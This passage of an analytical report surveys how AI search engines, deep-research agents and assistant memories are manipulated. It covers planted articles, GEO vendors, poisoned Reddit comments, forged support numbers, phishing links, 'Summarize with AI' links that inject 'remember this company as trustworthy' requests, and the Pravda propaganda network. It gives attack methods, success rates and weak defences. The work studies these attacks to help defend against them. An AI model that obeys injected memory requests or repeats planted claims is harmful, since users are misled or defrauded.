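A larger replication was more successful. The team invented ten more everyday subjects, such as a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, and published three articles about each. It then asked all ten platforms three questions about each subject every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted article and 28.8% contained a marker. These figures include the days before a platform found any of the articles, so the comparable figures from the earlier test are 17.5% and 7.5%.

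Nine of the ten subjects were cited at least once. The exception, a scented storage box, was never cited in 210 answers, apparently because the search systems misread or rewrote its name. A photography project was cited most often, in 58% of answers.

Liu and colleagues don't give separate replication rates for English-language and Chinese platforms. They report that Doubao, Yuanbao and Perplexity cited the widest range of subjects and that DeepSeek cited none. Eight platforms cited the photography project. Because DeepSeek was not among them, at most five were Chinese, so at least three of the four English-language platforms must have cited it. By the same reasoning, English-language platforms must have cited at least four of the ten subjects.

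DeepSeek's clean record has no established explanation. 寻空 (2026) reports in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that on 17 October 2026 DeepSeek announced a search service that filters out GEO manipulation, but notes that the announcement doesn't mean the filter catches every case. The announcement came six months after the experiments, so it can't explain their results. DeepSeek cited more domains per citation than any other platform, which may have made it harder for a few articles on a few sites to influence its answers, but the study did not test this.

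### Choice of site and number of posts

To compare publishing sites, the researchers wrote pairs of articles about five real but little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims about the destination. The researchers published one on a site that AI search cited often and the other on a site that it rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first.

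The team then kept adding articles on the losing side. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles before any AI platform cited one. A self-hosted WordPress site, which its publisher runs independently of any larger site, had 40 articles and no citations after a week.

Publishing more articles on a well-cited site increased citations, with diminishing returns. Six invented products received between 1 and 20 articles each on the same publishing platform. The product with one article received 24 citations across the ten AI platforms, and the product with 20 received 128, about five times as many. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles. The product and publication date changed along with the number of articles, so the number of articles may not explain the whole increase.

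A single article on a well-cited site beat many on a poorly cited one in all five pairs, but that is too few pairs to estimate how many articles on a poorly cited site would match one on a well-cited site.

The researchers deleted all 27 articles from the main test after eleven days and continued asking questions for four more days. Doubao kept citing the deleted articles on the Cactus Gravity Protocol the whole time, probably from stored copies.

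### A purchase from a GEO vendor

Companies already sell this kind of publication. The Star cites a market research estimate that China's GEO industry reached almost 35 billion yuan in 2025, up 67% in a year. According to China Media Project, three-month subscriptions sold on Chinese shopping sites cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan.

Liu and colleagues bought a much cheaper service, for $14. They invented a scientific imaging technique called PedoSAT and posed to the vendor as researchers who wanted more attention for a new publication. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had put 13 posts on five publishing platforms, four of which AI search often cited. Doubao cited one of the posts 88 minutes after the payment and repeated its markers, which had appeared in no answer before the purchase.

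The vendor's accounts were older ones with a history of posts about unrelated commercial subjects, which would help them get past a check aimed at newly opened accounts. A sudden change of topic, or near-identical posts on several sites within minutes, could expose them, though neither proves that somebody paid for the posts.

This was one order on one invented subject, with a confirmed result on one platform. It shows that the service can work, but not how often it does. The researchers reported their findings to all ten AI companies, and six platforms acknowledged them. The researchers could delete their own articles but could only request removal of the vendor's posts.

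### Why Germain's site worked and the WordPress site did not

Germain got a claim into ChatGPT's and Google's answers with one article on a personal website, while the Fudan team's 40 articles on a self-hosted site had no effect on the answers from ten platforms. The most obvious difference is that Germain had no competition, since nobody else had written about hot-dog contests for technology journalists. The Fudan articles described real places that other pages also covered, and each competed with a contradictory article on a better-cited site.

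The sites probably differed too. Germain is an established reporter, and search engines may already have been visiting the personal site and found links to it elsewhere. The study does not report whether any search engine had indexed the 40 articles on the WordPress site. If no crawler reached that site during the week, the number of articles would have made no difference. Germain's title was also close to the question people would ask a chatbot, though the Fudan articles had headings written to match questions too.

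Publicity can't explain why the hoax worked at first, because the BBC's article came afterwards, but it may well explain why the hoax lasted and why Notopoulos's article failed. Publishing the same invented claim on an old personal site and a new one would help to separate these explanations, but nobody has done this.

### What data voids explain

A data void explains much of what happened in both hoaxes, because no honest page covered the Apollo-9 or the South Dakota contest. This is consistent with the later corrections, since most chatbots changed their answers once journalists had filled the void by writing about the hoaxes.

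But a lack of other information about a subject isn't enough for planted pages to affect answers, because the engine still has to connect the user's question with them. The articles about the scented storage box had no effect, although there was as little other information about it as about the other subjects. Qwen never cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol in fifteen days of questions.

A void also doesn't explain why two models recommended the Apollo-9 to someone who had asked only for a wristband, since plenty of text exists about real wristbands. The planted reviews and rankings may have done well because shopping questions bring up that kind of page, but CCTV's demonstration included no comparison that could confirm this.

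None of these cases shows that planted pages can overturn well-covered facts. The closest was the Fudan team's test of the debate about programmers, but markers almost vanished from those answers, and the team did not measure whether the articles changed any answer's conclusion. The team also excluded health, finance and politics to avoid harming anyone, so its rates don't apply to those subjects. Germain expects chatbots to do well on questions such as what Plato's big ideas were, because so many sources agree.

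Many questions that matter to buyers are about real products whose sellers may have written much of what an engine can find about them. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it drew on a list in which a company had ranked itself first. Gizmodo describes AI answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts that came directly from press releases, and a brand of cannabis gummies that AI falsely described as free from side effects.

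## Forum comments that change research reports

Germain and the Fudan team published new pages and had to wait for search systems to find them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early laboratory study, skipped that step by putting planted texts directly into the document stores that a question-answering system searched. The three stores held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, taken from Wikipedia and the wider web. For each store, the researchers took 100 questions, chose a wrong answer to each and added five short texts that supported it. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions for the three stores.

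Planting five texts among millions worked because the system passed the model only the five texts that best matched the question. In the first store, about 96% of those were planted. When the researchers retrieved 50 texts instead, so that genuine ones outnumbered planted ones by about nine to one, the attack's success rate on the second store fell from 99% to 41%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that uses only one planted text per question.

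Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the store and knew the question in advance. They consider write access realistic because anyone can edit Wikipedia or put up a website. But a page on the open web still has to appear in the search results, and the Fudan team's 40 WordPress articles went uncited for a week. Knowing the exact wording of the question mattered less, since the success rate on the first store fell only from 97% to 87% when GPT-4 reworded the questions. Each text worked for a single question, though, and the planted texts reached the search results for only 0.3% of other questions.

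*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) drops both assumptions. It targets deep-research agents, AI systems that run many web searches on one question and write a cited report. The attacker has an ordinary account on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia and knows what topic people will ask about, but not their questions. They add a sentence or two to a page that search engines already return, rather than publishing a new one.

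### Why the same pages keep coming back

Varied searches may not protect a deep-research agent's report, because this attacker needs only one page to keep appearing among the sources. The agent splits a question into many searches, and an outsider can't predict how it will word them. Wen and colleagues found that rewording a question changed which websites the Gemini models cited. Even so, one or two pages can stay on a list of sources while the others change with every wording.

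The Cornell team tested three open-source agents, all of which used Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. STORM researches a question from several perspectives, Co-STORM stages a discussion between agents, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics. The 176 test questions covered 11 topics, including how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract, where to have brunch in Detroit and which cryptocurrency to buy.

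To measure how often a page comes back, the researchers defined its recurrence:

$$r(p)=\frac{n_p}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions on one topic, and $n_p$ is the number of those questions for which a given agent retrieves page $p$. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 1.

User-generated content (text that ordinary account holders can add to a site) made up 17% to 23% of the pages the three agents retrieved. Reddit supplied more than half of it. STORM retrieved 163 of these pages for at least two questions on the same topic, while Co-STORM retrieved 54 and OmniThink retrieved 40.

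The searches are worded differently but all concern the same narrow subject, and on some subjects much of the useful text is in forums. People who have fought to cancel an Xfinity contract write about it on Reddit, and one long thread can match a dozen phrasings of the question. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages on that topic but only one on weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate those results.

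The choice of questions also helped. The 176 questions were 16 basic ones and ten rewordings of each by GPT-5.1, so the eleven versions of a question would be expected to lead to some of the same pages. The researchers chose topics where community advice is useful and someone could gain from manipulation, and they say the set doesn't represent web searches in general.

### Exposure, citation and mention

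Suppose someone adds a comment praising Halvern, the fictional dehumidifier maker, to a Reddit thread about quiet appliances. If the agent's searches return the thread with the comment included, the researchers call this exposure. If the report links to the thread, that is a citation, and if it names Halvern, that is a mention. The researchers counted citations and mentions separately because a report can cite the thread without naming Halvern.

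The researchers' software, GEOSTORM, intercepted the search results and added the planted text to the chosen page before the agent saw it, so nothing was posted on the live web. If the search didn't return that page, the software added no text. All the promoted products and services were fictional. In one run, one added sentence about an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin led Co-STORM to describe the restaurant as "highly recommended", with a link to the Reddit thread.

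For the main test, the team added about 13 words to one page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports citing the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports naming the product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports naming it, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

No report named an invented product without exposure, so the overall mention rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the mention rate given exposure. For Co-STORM:

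$$\Pr[M]=\Pr[E]\times\Pr[M\mid E]=0.606\times0.506\approx0.307$$

Out of every 100 reports, about 61 drew on the altered page and about 31 named the fake product. The study's abstract misleadingly gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text. In the results, that range is the share that named the product among only the reports that drew on the altered page (last row of the table).

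The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM takes in every search snippet it receives, so it cited the altered page whenever its searches returned that page. OmniThink keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report, which filtered out some of the planted text.

Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall mention rate to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Much of the gain came from greater exposure, which rose from 57.4% to 78.7% for OmniThink.

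The results also varied by topic. After exposure, the agents named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of an unknown coin than of an unknown towing service. The rates for single topics are rough because they are based on few reports.

The attacker in these tests also had some advantages over the one the researchers describe. The team chose each page from logs of the agents' own searches, which an outsider wouldn't have. They also gave the model that wrote the planted text 80% of the questions on the topic. An attacker who knew only the topic might choose a worse page or write a less relevant comment.

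### Short snippets and whole threads

The team varied the length of the planted text on the Xfinity topic. With about 8 words, the agents usually cited the altered page but named the invented service in only 15% to 43% of exposed reports. With 13 words, they named it in 50% to 72%. Co-STORM and STORM nearly reached their highest rates at around 20 words, and longer text, up to 131 words, did not raise them further. OmniThink showed no clear pattern.

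The agents saw little text besides the planted words. Reddit blocks the simple page requests that the three agents make, so they saw only the search engine's snippet of about 25 words. The planted words made up roughly a third of the altered snippet. The researchers call the end of the text the least favourable position for an attacker. That is fair for a whole page, but in the snippet test the agent was guaranteed to see text added there. On the real web, Google decides which part of a thread to show, and it may well leave out the last comment.

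A second experiment avoided this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads from an archive. The team added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. The threads typically ran to 1,000 words, and the planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. After exposure, Co-STORM still named the invented product in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%.

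Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the one-page snippet test and find little or modest change. Compared with the three-page snippet test, which is a closer match, the rates fell by 9 to 12 percentage points. Co-STORM's exposure also dropped, from 66.1% to 35.7%, so 18.8% of all its reports named the product, down from 40.9% in the snippet test. Using whole threads noticeably weakened the attack, but a comment making up a few percent of the text could still get its product into a report.

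### Questions about supplements

After moderators of supplement forums complained about planted posts, the researchers tested Co-STORM on a riskier subject. They collected 460 questions from Reddit posts in which people were deciding whether to take a substance and kept those about compounds with little or no good evidence behind them. US regulators have not approved most of these compounds for medical use. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist.

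Co-STORM was exposed to the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports named the fake compound (10% of all reports and 46.5% of the exposed ones). The questions varied much more than the rewordings in the main test, and exposure was about a third as high, but exposed reports named the compound at nearly the same rate. The main difficulty in influencing many different questions is therefore exposing the agent to the comment.

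The software counted reports that contained the compound's name, whether or not they recommended it. One of the published examples says only that some users had switched to it for better results. A reader already considering an unapproved substance could still act on that.

### Newer models and commercial agents

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and a stronger model might not be misled by a planted comment. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models as search agents in a simulated web of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones. The planted pages promoted invented brands and ranged from bare claims to pages with apparent test reports and certificates. The agents answered 120 shopping questions, and the researchers counted how often agents exposed to planted pages endorsed an invented brand. Faint praise, such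 as calling a brand worth considering, counted as an endorsement.

Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 29.7% of exposed runs with the bare claims and 51.6% with the most elaborate pages, compared with 33.3% and 46.8% for GPT-5.6. Across all ten models and all versions of the pages, the rate ranged from 27% to 69%. The planted texts were whole pages rather than comments, so the results aren't directly comparable with Cornell's, but they give no reason to think the problem is solved in newer models.

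Bi and colleagues also found that, in the two models they compared, agents endorsed fewer fake brands when they could search again and choose which pages to open than when they had to answer from a single search. The difference held even when both kinds of agent had seen planted material. Repeated searching can help an agent after exposure, although it also gives a planted comment more chances to turn up. The agents rarely used it to check a suspicious brand. Without a prompt urging caution, they looked for and found independent evidence about the brand in only about 2% of exposed runs.

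The Cornell team put the 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and examined the citations. They did not attack any commercial deep-research product, because they couldn't intercept searches on OpenAI's or Google's servers and considered it unethical to plant false text on the live web. Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 12.1% were to user-generated content, and one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity appeared in the answers to 19 questions. Only three of OpenAI's 748 citations, or 0.4%, were to such content.

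Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that Gemini may be vulnerable, since it relies on recurring pages that strangers can edit. It is unknown whether Gemini would repeat a planted comment. OpenAI's low figure is harder to interpret because its agent may avoid forums or may read them without citing them. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use Reddit's content.

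### Blocking forums, screening sources and checking reports

The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. The Cornell team blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. The team did not search for replacements for the blocked sources, so the average number of sources per report fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An automated grader scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

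Those small losses give little support to the researchers' claim that blocking degrades the reports. They argue that their measures are weak, because the grader mainly rewards the model's skill in putting a report together and the diversity measure may miss the loss of first-hand accounts. That is plausible, since a well-written report on cancelling a contract could score well without the advice that only former customers have. But it also means that the experiment hasn't established how much blocking harms the reports. A comparison by people who needed the answers would be more informative.

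A blocklist can also miss sites where users can post. Xfinity's own customer forum, which wasn't one of the eight blocked sites, appears among the sources in the study's sample reports. The Fudan team found that ordinary users could publish on more than half of the sites that AI search cited most, which suggests that a thorough blocklist would have to be long.

The second defence was to screen each source before the agent used it. A common filter measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. It works against attacks that rely on strings of odd characters, which are hard to predict. The Cornell team compared 300 genuine snippets with 300 containing planted text and found the planted ones slightly more fluent. A filter that removed the least predictable text would therefore tend to discard real people's posts and keep the advertising. Removing the most predictable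 text instead wouldn't help much. Given one snippet of each kind, the best of three measures identified the planted one only about two times in three, when guessing would be right half the time. Perplexity filtering had already failed against the texts in PoisonedRAG, which GPT-4 had written in ordinary prose.

Another way to screen sources is to have a language model judge each one. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how well this would detect planted text, but they calculated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. The smaller increase seems manageable. Their stronger objection is that such a filter would also remove honest posts that happen to recommend a product, and nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine comments to train a better one on.

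The third defence was to check the finished report. The researchers compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean one on the same question, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical texts. For Co-STORM the average was 0.857, while clean reports on different questions within the same topic averaged 0.723. The manipulated reports were hard to tell from clean ones because the planted text had changed only a sentence or two. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a fairer baseline, but in practice a company running one of these agents has no clean copy to compare with.

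These tests cover only a few simple versions of each defence. Other methods change how the model weighs its sources while it writes.

### What moderators can catch

The Cornell simulation assumed that the planted comment would stay online. On a real forum, a moderator might delete it before a search engine indexed it, and the researchers didn't measure how often that happens. Such deletions could lower the success rates considerably on well-run forums.

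In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported on r/biohackers, a Reddit community that discusses supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy were posting there to influence chatbots' answers. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects and, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026), moved the discussion into weekly threads. Like site blocking, but on a smaller scale, the ban also restricts honest users who want to talk about peptides.

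One of the moderators later gave an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After others replied, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderator, who eventually deleted the thread, believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes a similar suspicion in a skincare community, where a user who was asked about one acne spray praised another brand's.

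Companies advertise this as a service. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* quotes the firm RedRover, which offers clients "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts". The moderators' reports are good evidence that sellers are trying to influence chatbots, but they don't show how often chatbots have repeated these posts.

A single comment is hard to judge on its own. Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can't forbid people from recommending a restaurant just because an AI might read the comment. In the cholesterol thread, a late edit and a suspicious sequence of replies together revealed the manipulation. A 13-word comment in an old thread would provide much less evidence.

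Reddit uses language models to catch about 25,000 spammy posts or comments a day, according to Tech Brew's *The front page of the internet has an AI slop problem*. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's newer tools have cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Removing fake votes should make it harder to push a planted comment to the top of a thread, where a search snippet is more likely to include it. But these figures cover spam of every kind and count what Reddit caught. Measuring how well moderation protects research agents would require counting the planted comments that stay up long enough to be indexed.

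## False support numbers and altered assistant memories

Much of the planted text described so far promotes a product, but fraudsters also plant text to get people to phone them. In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published a study of a campaign called Dark Sourcery, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews gave users false contact details for well-known companies. Some marketers have instead used links containing instructions for the user's assistant to remember their company as a trustworthy source. Microsoft reported on those links in February 2026.

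### Forged support pages

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026) reports that the fraudsters choose situations such as cancelled flights, refunds and locked bank accounts, because someone under stress may call the number in an AI's answer without checking the company's website. They publish forged posts, reviews, support pages and, above all, PDF files. This material has appeared on Instagram, Medium and GitHub Pages, in YouTube video descriptions, and on government and university websites.

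Some of those websites belong to universities, charities and museums. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes fraudsters who break into these sites and leave PDF files that the administrators don't notice. A search system that treats a university's domain as reliable may then treat the forged file as reliable too.

A person who calls the number reaches a professional-sounding call centre. The centre offers to carry out the task but charges far more than the official price, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Other callers lose card details or passwords. The researchers stress in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) that nobody hacked the models.

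The researchers built a system that checked answers from the three products and the sources behind them. It recorded an attack when an answer contained a wrong phone number, email address or web link from a source apparently created to spread it. They found tens of thousands of malicious pages and attacks on customers of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo.

This is better evidence than a count of fake pages, because every case includes an AI answer that repeated the false detail. But a count of 374 brands doesn't measure how likely a Lufthansa passenger is to get a false answer. In most cases, the false detail did not appear every time the researchers repeated a question, and they tested only in English.

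The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers fall outside the programme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. It has a separate spam policy for its search results, so this reply doesn't mean it tolerates the forged pages. OpenAI closed the report because it could not reproduce the findings reliably. This is a poor reason to dismiss an attack on retrieval, because ChatGPT retrieves different pages when people repeat a question. A false number that appears in one answer out of fifty will still reach potential callers if enough people ask. Asking each question many times and measuring the share of false answers would be a better test.

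Globes reports that several of the impersonated companies also declined to act because nobody had breached their own systems. AI search may keep reading cached copies of a forged page after a site removes it, much as Doubao kept citing the Fudan team's articles after the team had deleted them.

Other security companies had already described this kind of fraud. Aurascape (2025) reported what it believed was the first real campaign of this kind, which placed false airline numbers on hacked government and university sites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. Gizmodo named Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the affected products. Graphika, a company that tracks online manipulation, found an AI summary that gave Apple Pay users a false support number. The fraud is very probably real because several teams reported similar cases, but these findings don't show how common it is.

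### What victims lost

Couch-Friedman, an ombudsman columnist at the travel site The Points Guy, regularly helps travellers who lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number they found through Google. Couch-Friedman writes that Google's AI Overviews and its chatbot-style search, AI Mode, now present such numbers as official.

Its detailed example is Marcia Hannon, who was trying to change a group's tickets with Swiss International Air Lines. She called the number Google displayed and signed a card authorization for a supposed agent. A merchant unconnected with the airline then tried to charge the card $4,500, but American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it.

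The column doesn't say whether Hannon found the number in an AI answer or in an ordinary search result, and nothing in it connects the call to Dark Sourcery. Fake support lines have appeared in ordinary search results for years. Hannon's case is good evidence that these lines take people's money, but it can't show how much AI answers have added to the losses.

### Phishing links in AI answers

Netcraft, a security company, has measured a rate for a related fraud. Phishing pages imitate a real company's website to steal passwords or payments. In June 2026 Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, which came out that August, gives these results:

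| | Total | Malicious | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,905 | 1.7% | 49 |
| Links | 20,706 | 0.28% | 58 |

The percentages differ because answers contained about seven links on average. The share of answers matters more to a user. About one answer in 59 included a link to a malicious site, and Perplexity returned the most of these links. In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. In another, an AI search engine recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

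Netcraft ran a similar test in 2025 and found that 34% of the websites in the answers did not belong to the brand in question. That figure counted every site the brand didn't control, including unregistered and unused addresses that the models had made up, while the 1.7% from 2026 counts only malicious links. The drop therefore doesn't mean that AI search has become safer. The problem has changed, since the newer links lead to working sites that criminals control.

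The 2026 test may also understate the risk for customers of smaller companies. In Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, which Netcraft attributes to the smaller institutions appearing less in training data. Smaller companies probably also have fewer genuine pages in search results, which would help a fake one stand out.

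Netcraft's figures can't establish its claim that criminals are exploiting GEO, because an ordinary phishing page can turn up in a search even if its author never thought about chatbots. The company also has an interest in the claim, since it advises brands to look for such pages and have them removed, a service it sells. The counts are still useful as a measure of how often the four products offered a malicious link, but Netcraft did not report whether anyone lost money through one.

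### A link that carries a request

A web address can contain text as well as a location. For example, a link to a search engine can include the search words, so the results appear as soon as the page opens. Many AI assistants accept similar links, which open a new conversation with a request already filled in.

Suppose Halvern, the fictional dehumidifier maker, puts a "Summarize with AI" button under its article. When a reader clicks it, their assistant opens with a request to summarize the page and to remember Halvern as a reliable source on dehumidifiers. The reader wanted only the summary, but the assistant receives both requests as if the reader had typed them. This is a form of prompt injection, but the instruction arrives where the user's own words normally go instead of being hidden in a web page.

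Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses, one of them a security vendor, and several of the requests promoted health or financial sites. Microsoft traced the practice, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", to free tools, including website plugins, that marketers advertise as a way to get cited in future AI answers.

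These numbers are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request, or whether anyone later received a biased answer. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It demonstrates a changed memory with a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft also uses the report to promote Defender, its security product. But its count probably misses many buttons on ordinary web pages, because it covers only links found in email.

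### Why one click can affect later conversations

If the assistant had no memory, the reader's click would affect only one conversation. But many assistants now save facts about their users, such as preferred formats, current projects and standing instructions. The assistant stores these notes outside the model and adds relevant ones to its input in later conversations. If it has saved the note about Halvern, it may recommend Halvern's dehumidifiers months later, when the reader has forgotten the button. It can do this without any change to the model's weights and without retrieving Halvern's article.

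Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested how far a false memory can travel. Their attack succeeds only if three things happen:

$$I=I_{\mathrm{inj}}\times I_{\mathrm{ret}}\times I_{\mathrm{use}}$$

Each term is 1 if its step works and 0 if it fails. The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false memory ($I_{\mathrm{inj}}$), brings it back in a later conversation ($I_{\mathrm{ret}}$) and acts on it ($I_{\mathrm{use}}$).

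The researchers hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and had assistants read them. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, saving only 15 out of 200 false memories meant to change how it used tools. In systems where a separate program managed the memories, all three steps succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of later conversations, depending on the model.

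These results show that the mechanism can work, but they don't fill the gap in Microsoft's report. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their instructions over many rounds of trial and error, while the marketers' requests were simple. The researchers' instructions also arrived in documents, which an assistant might recognize as somebody else's text. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poisoning affected every memory system it tested, but to very different degrees.

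Many of the sites that used these buttons have comment sections. Microsoft says an assistant that has learned to treat a whole site as authoritative might also give extra weight to comments strangers post there, including planted ones. Microsoft reports no case of this.

### Why one defence misses the other attack

A forged support page works only if a search retrieves it and the model accepts its content as true. A request in a link doesn't need a search, but it works only if the assistant follows it. A filter for commands may catch the request but will miss the forged page and Halvern's invented noise test. Checking phone numbers against the airline's own website would catch the forged page, but not a request to trust Halvern, because that request contains no fact to check.

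*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured one side of this gap in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company builds. Its filter caught 83.2% of prompt injections hidden in outside content and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. But it accepted all 360 plain false statements it was given, such as a wrong number of playlists on a user's Spotify account. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored text, yet the share of questions about past conversations that the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

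Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind would hardly help, because nothing in the wording of a false statement shows that it is false. The filter would need access to the user's actual number of playlists, and if that were available, the assistant wouldn't need the memory.

The system's other defence was to rank memories by their source as well as their relevance:

$$\mathrm{score}=a\cdot\mathrm{similarity}+b\cdot\mathrm{trust}$$

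Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question, and trust depends on whether the memory came from the user or from an outside source such as a web page. With the original settings, a trusted memory could outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted one led by less than 0.175 in similarity. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity by echoing the question, so this defence had no measurable effect.

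Giving trust more weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the outside material was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, the system excluded them too, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this formula works in both situations and suggests instead reserving a limited number of places for outside material, which the paper does not test. The results reflect poorly on Karunanidhi's own product, which makes them more credible than most vendor research.

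Source labels have a further weakness against the "Summarize with AI" buttons. *CAPTURE* (2026) found that a defence relying only on source labels did better than its own memory defence when the attack came through an untrusted channel, but not when the attacker and the user wrote the same kind of sentence. A request from a clicked button is probably the second kind of case, since it reaches the assistant as the user's own input.

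### Microsoft's fixes

Microsoft says that Copilot now filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, monitors for new attacks and lets users see and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. That is encouraging, but the company doesn't say which protection stopped the behaviour or how many cases it tried. Separating users' instructions from outside content should work better against text hidden in a document than against a button, for the same reason that source labels do.

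Users can protect themselves by checking where an AI button leads before clicking it and by looking through their assistant's saved memories. In Copilot, a user can open a list of saved memories, remove individual entries or switch the feature off, although Microsoft calls the manipulation invisible. Microsoft also gives companies searches that find suspicious links in email and Teams messages and show who clicked them. A click doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything, so someone still has to check that user's memories.

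## The Pravda network and state propaganda aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. Few people read them, and several research groups believe the intended audience is AI systems. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) named this tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with propaganda so that language models learn from it or cite it.

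A model can learn from a text during training or cite it after a search. Much of the confusion about the Pravda network comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

### Origin and output

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024), which describes 193 connected websites. The oldest date from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the operators added 41 sites, mainly for Russian speakers in Ukraine. In June 2023 they launched five "pravda" (Russian for "truth") sites for readers in Western countries.

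The sites published no original reporting. Software copied text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and put it through machine translation. One French article mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, confirmed the link in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) after finding TigerWeb's logo on archived copies of the network's early sites. The European Union sanctioned the company and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in 2025, but the sites kept publishing. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) counts more than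 150 websites and 80 languages.

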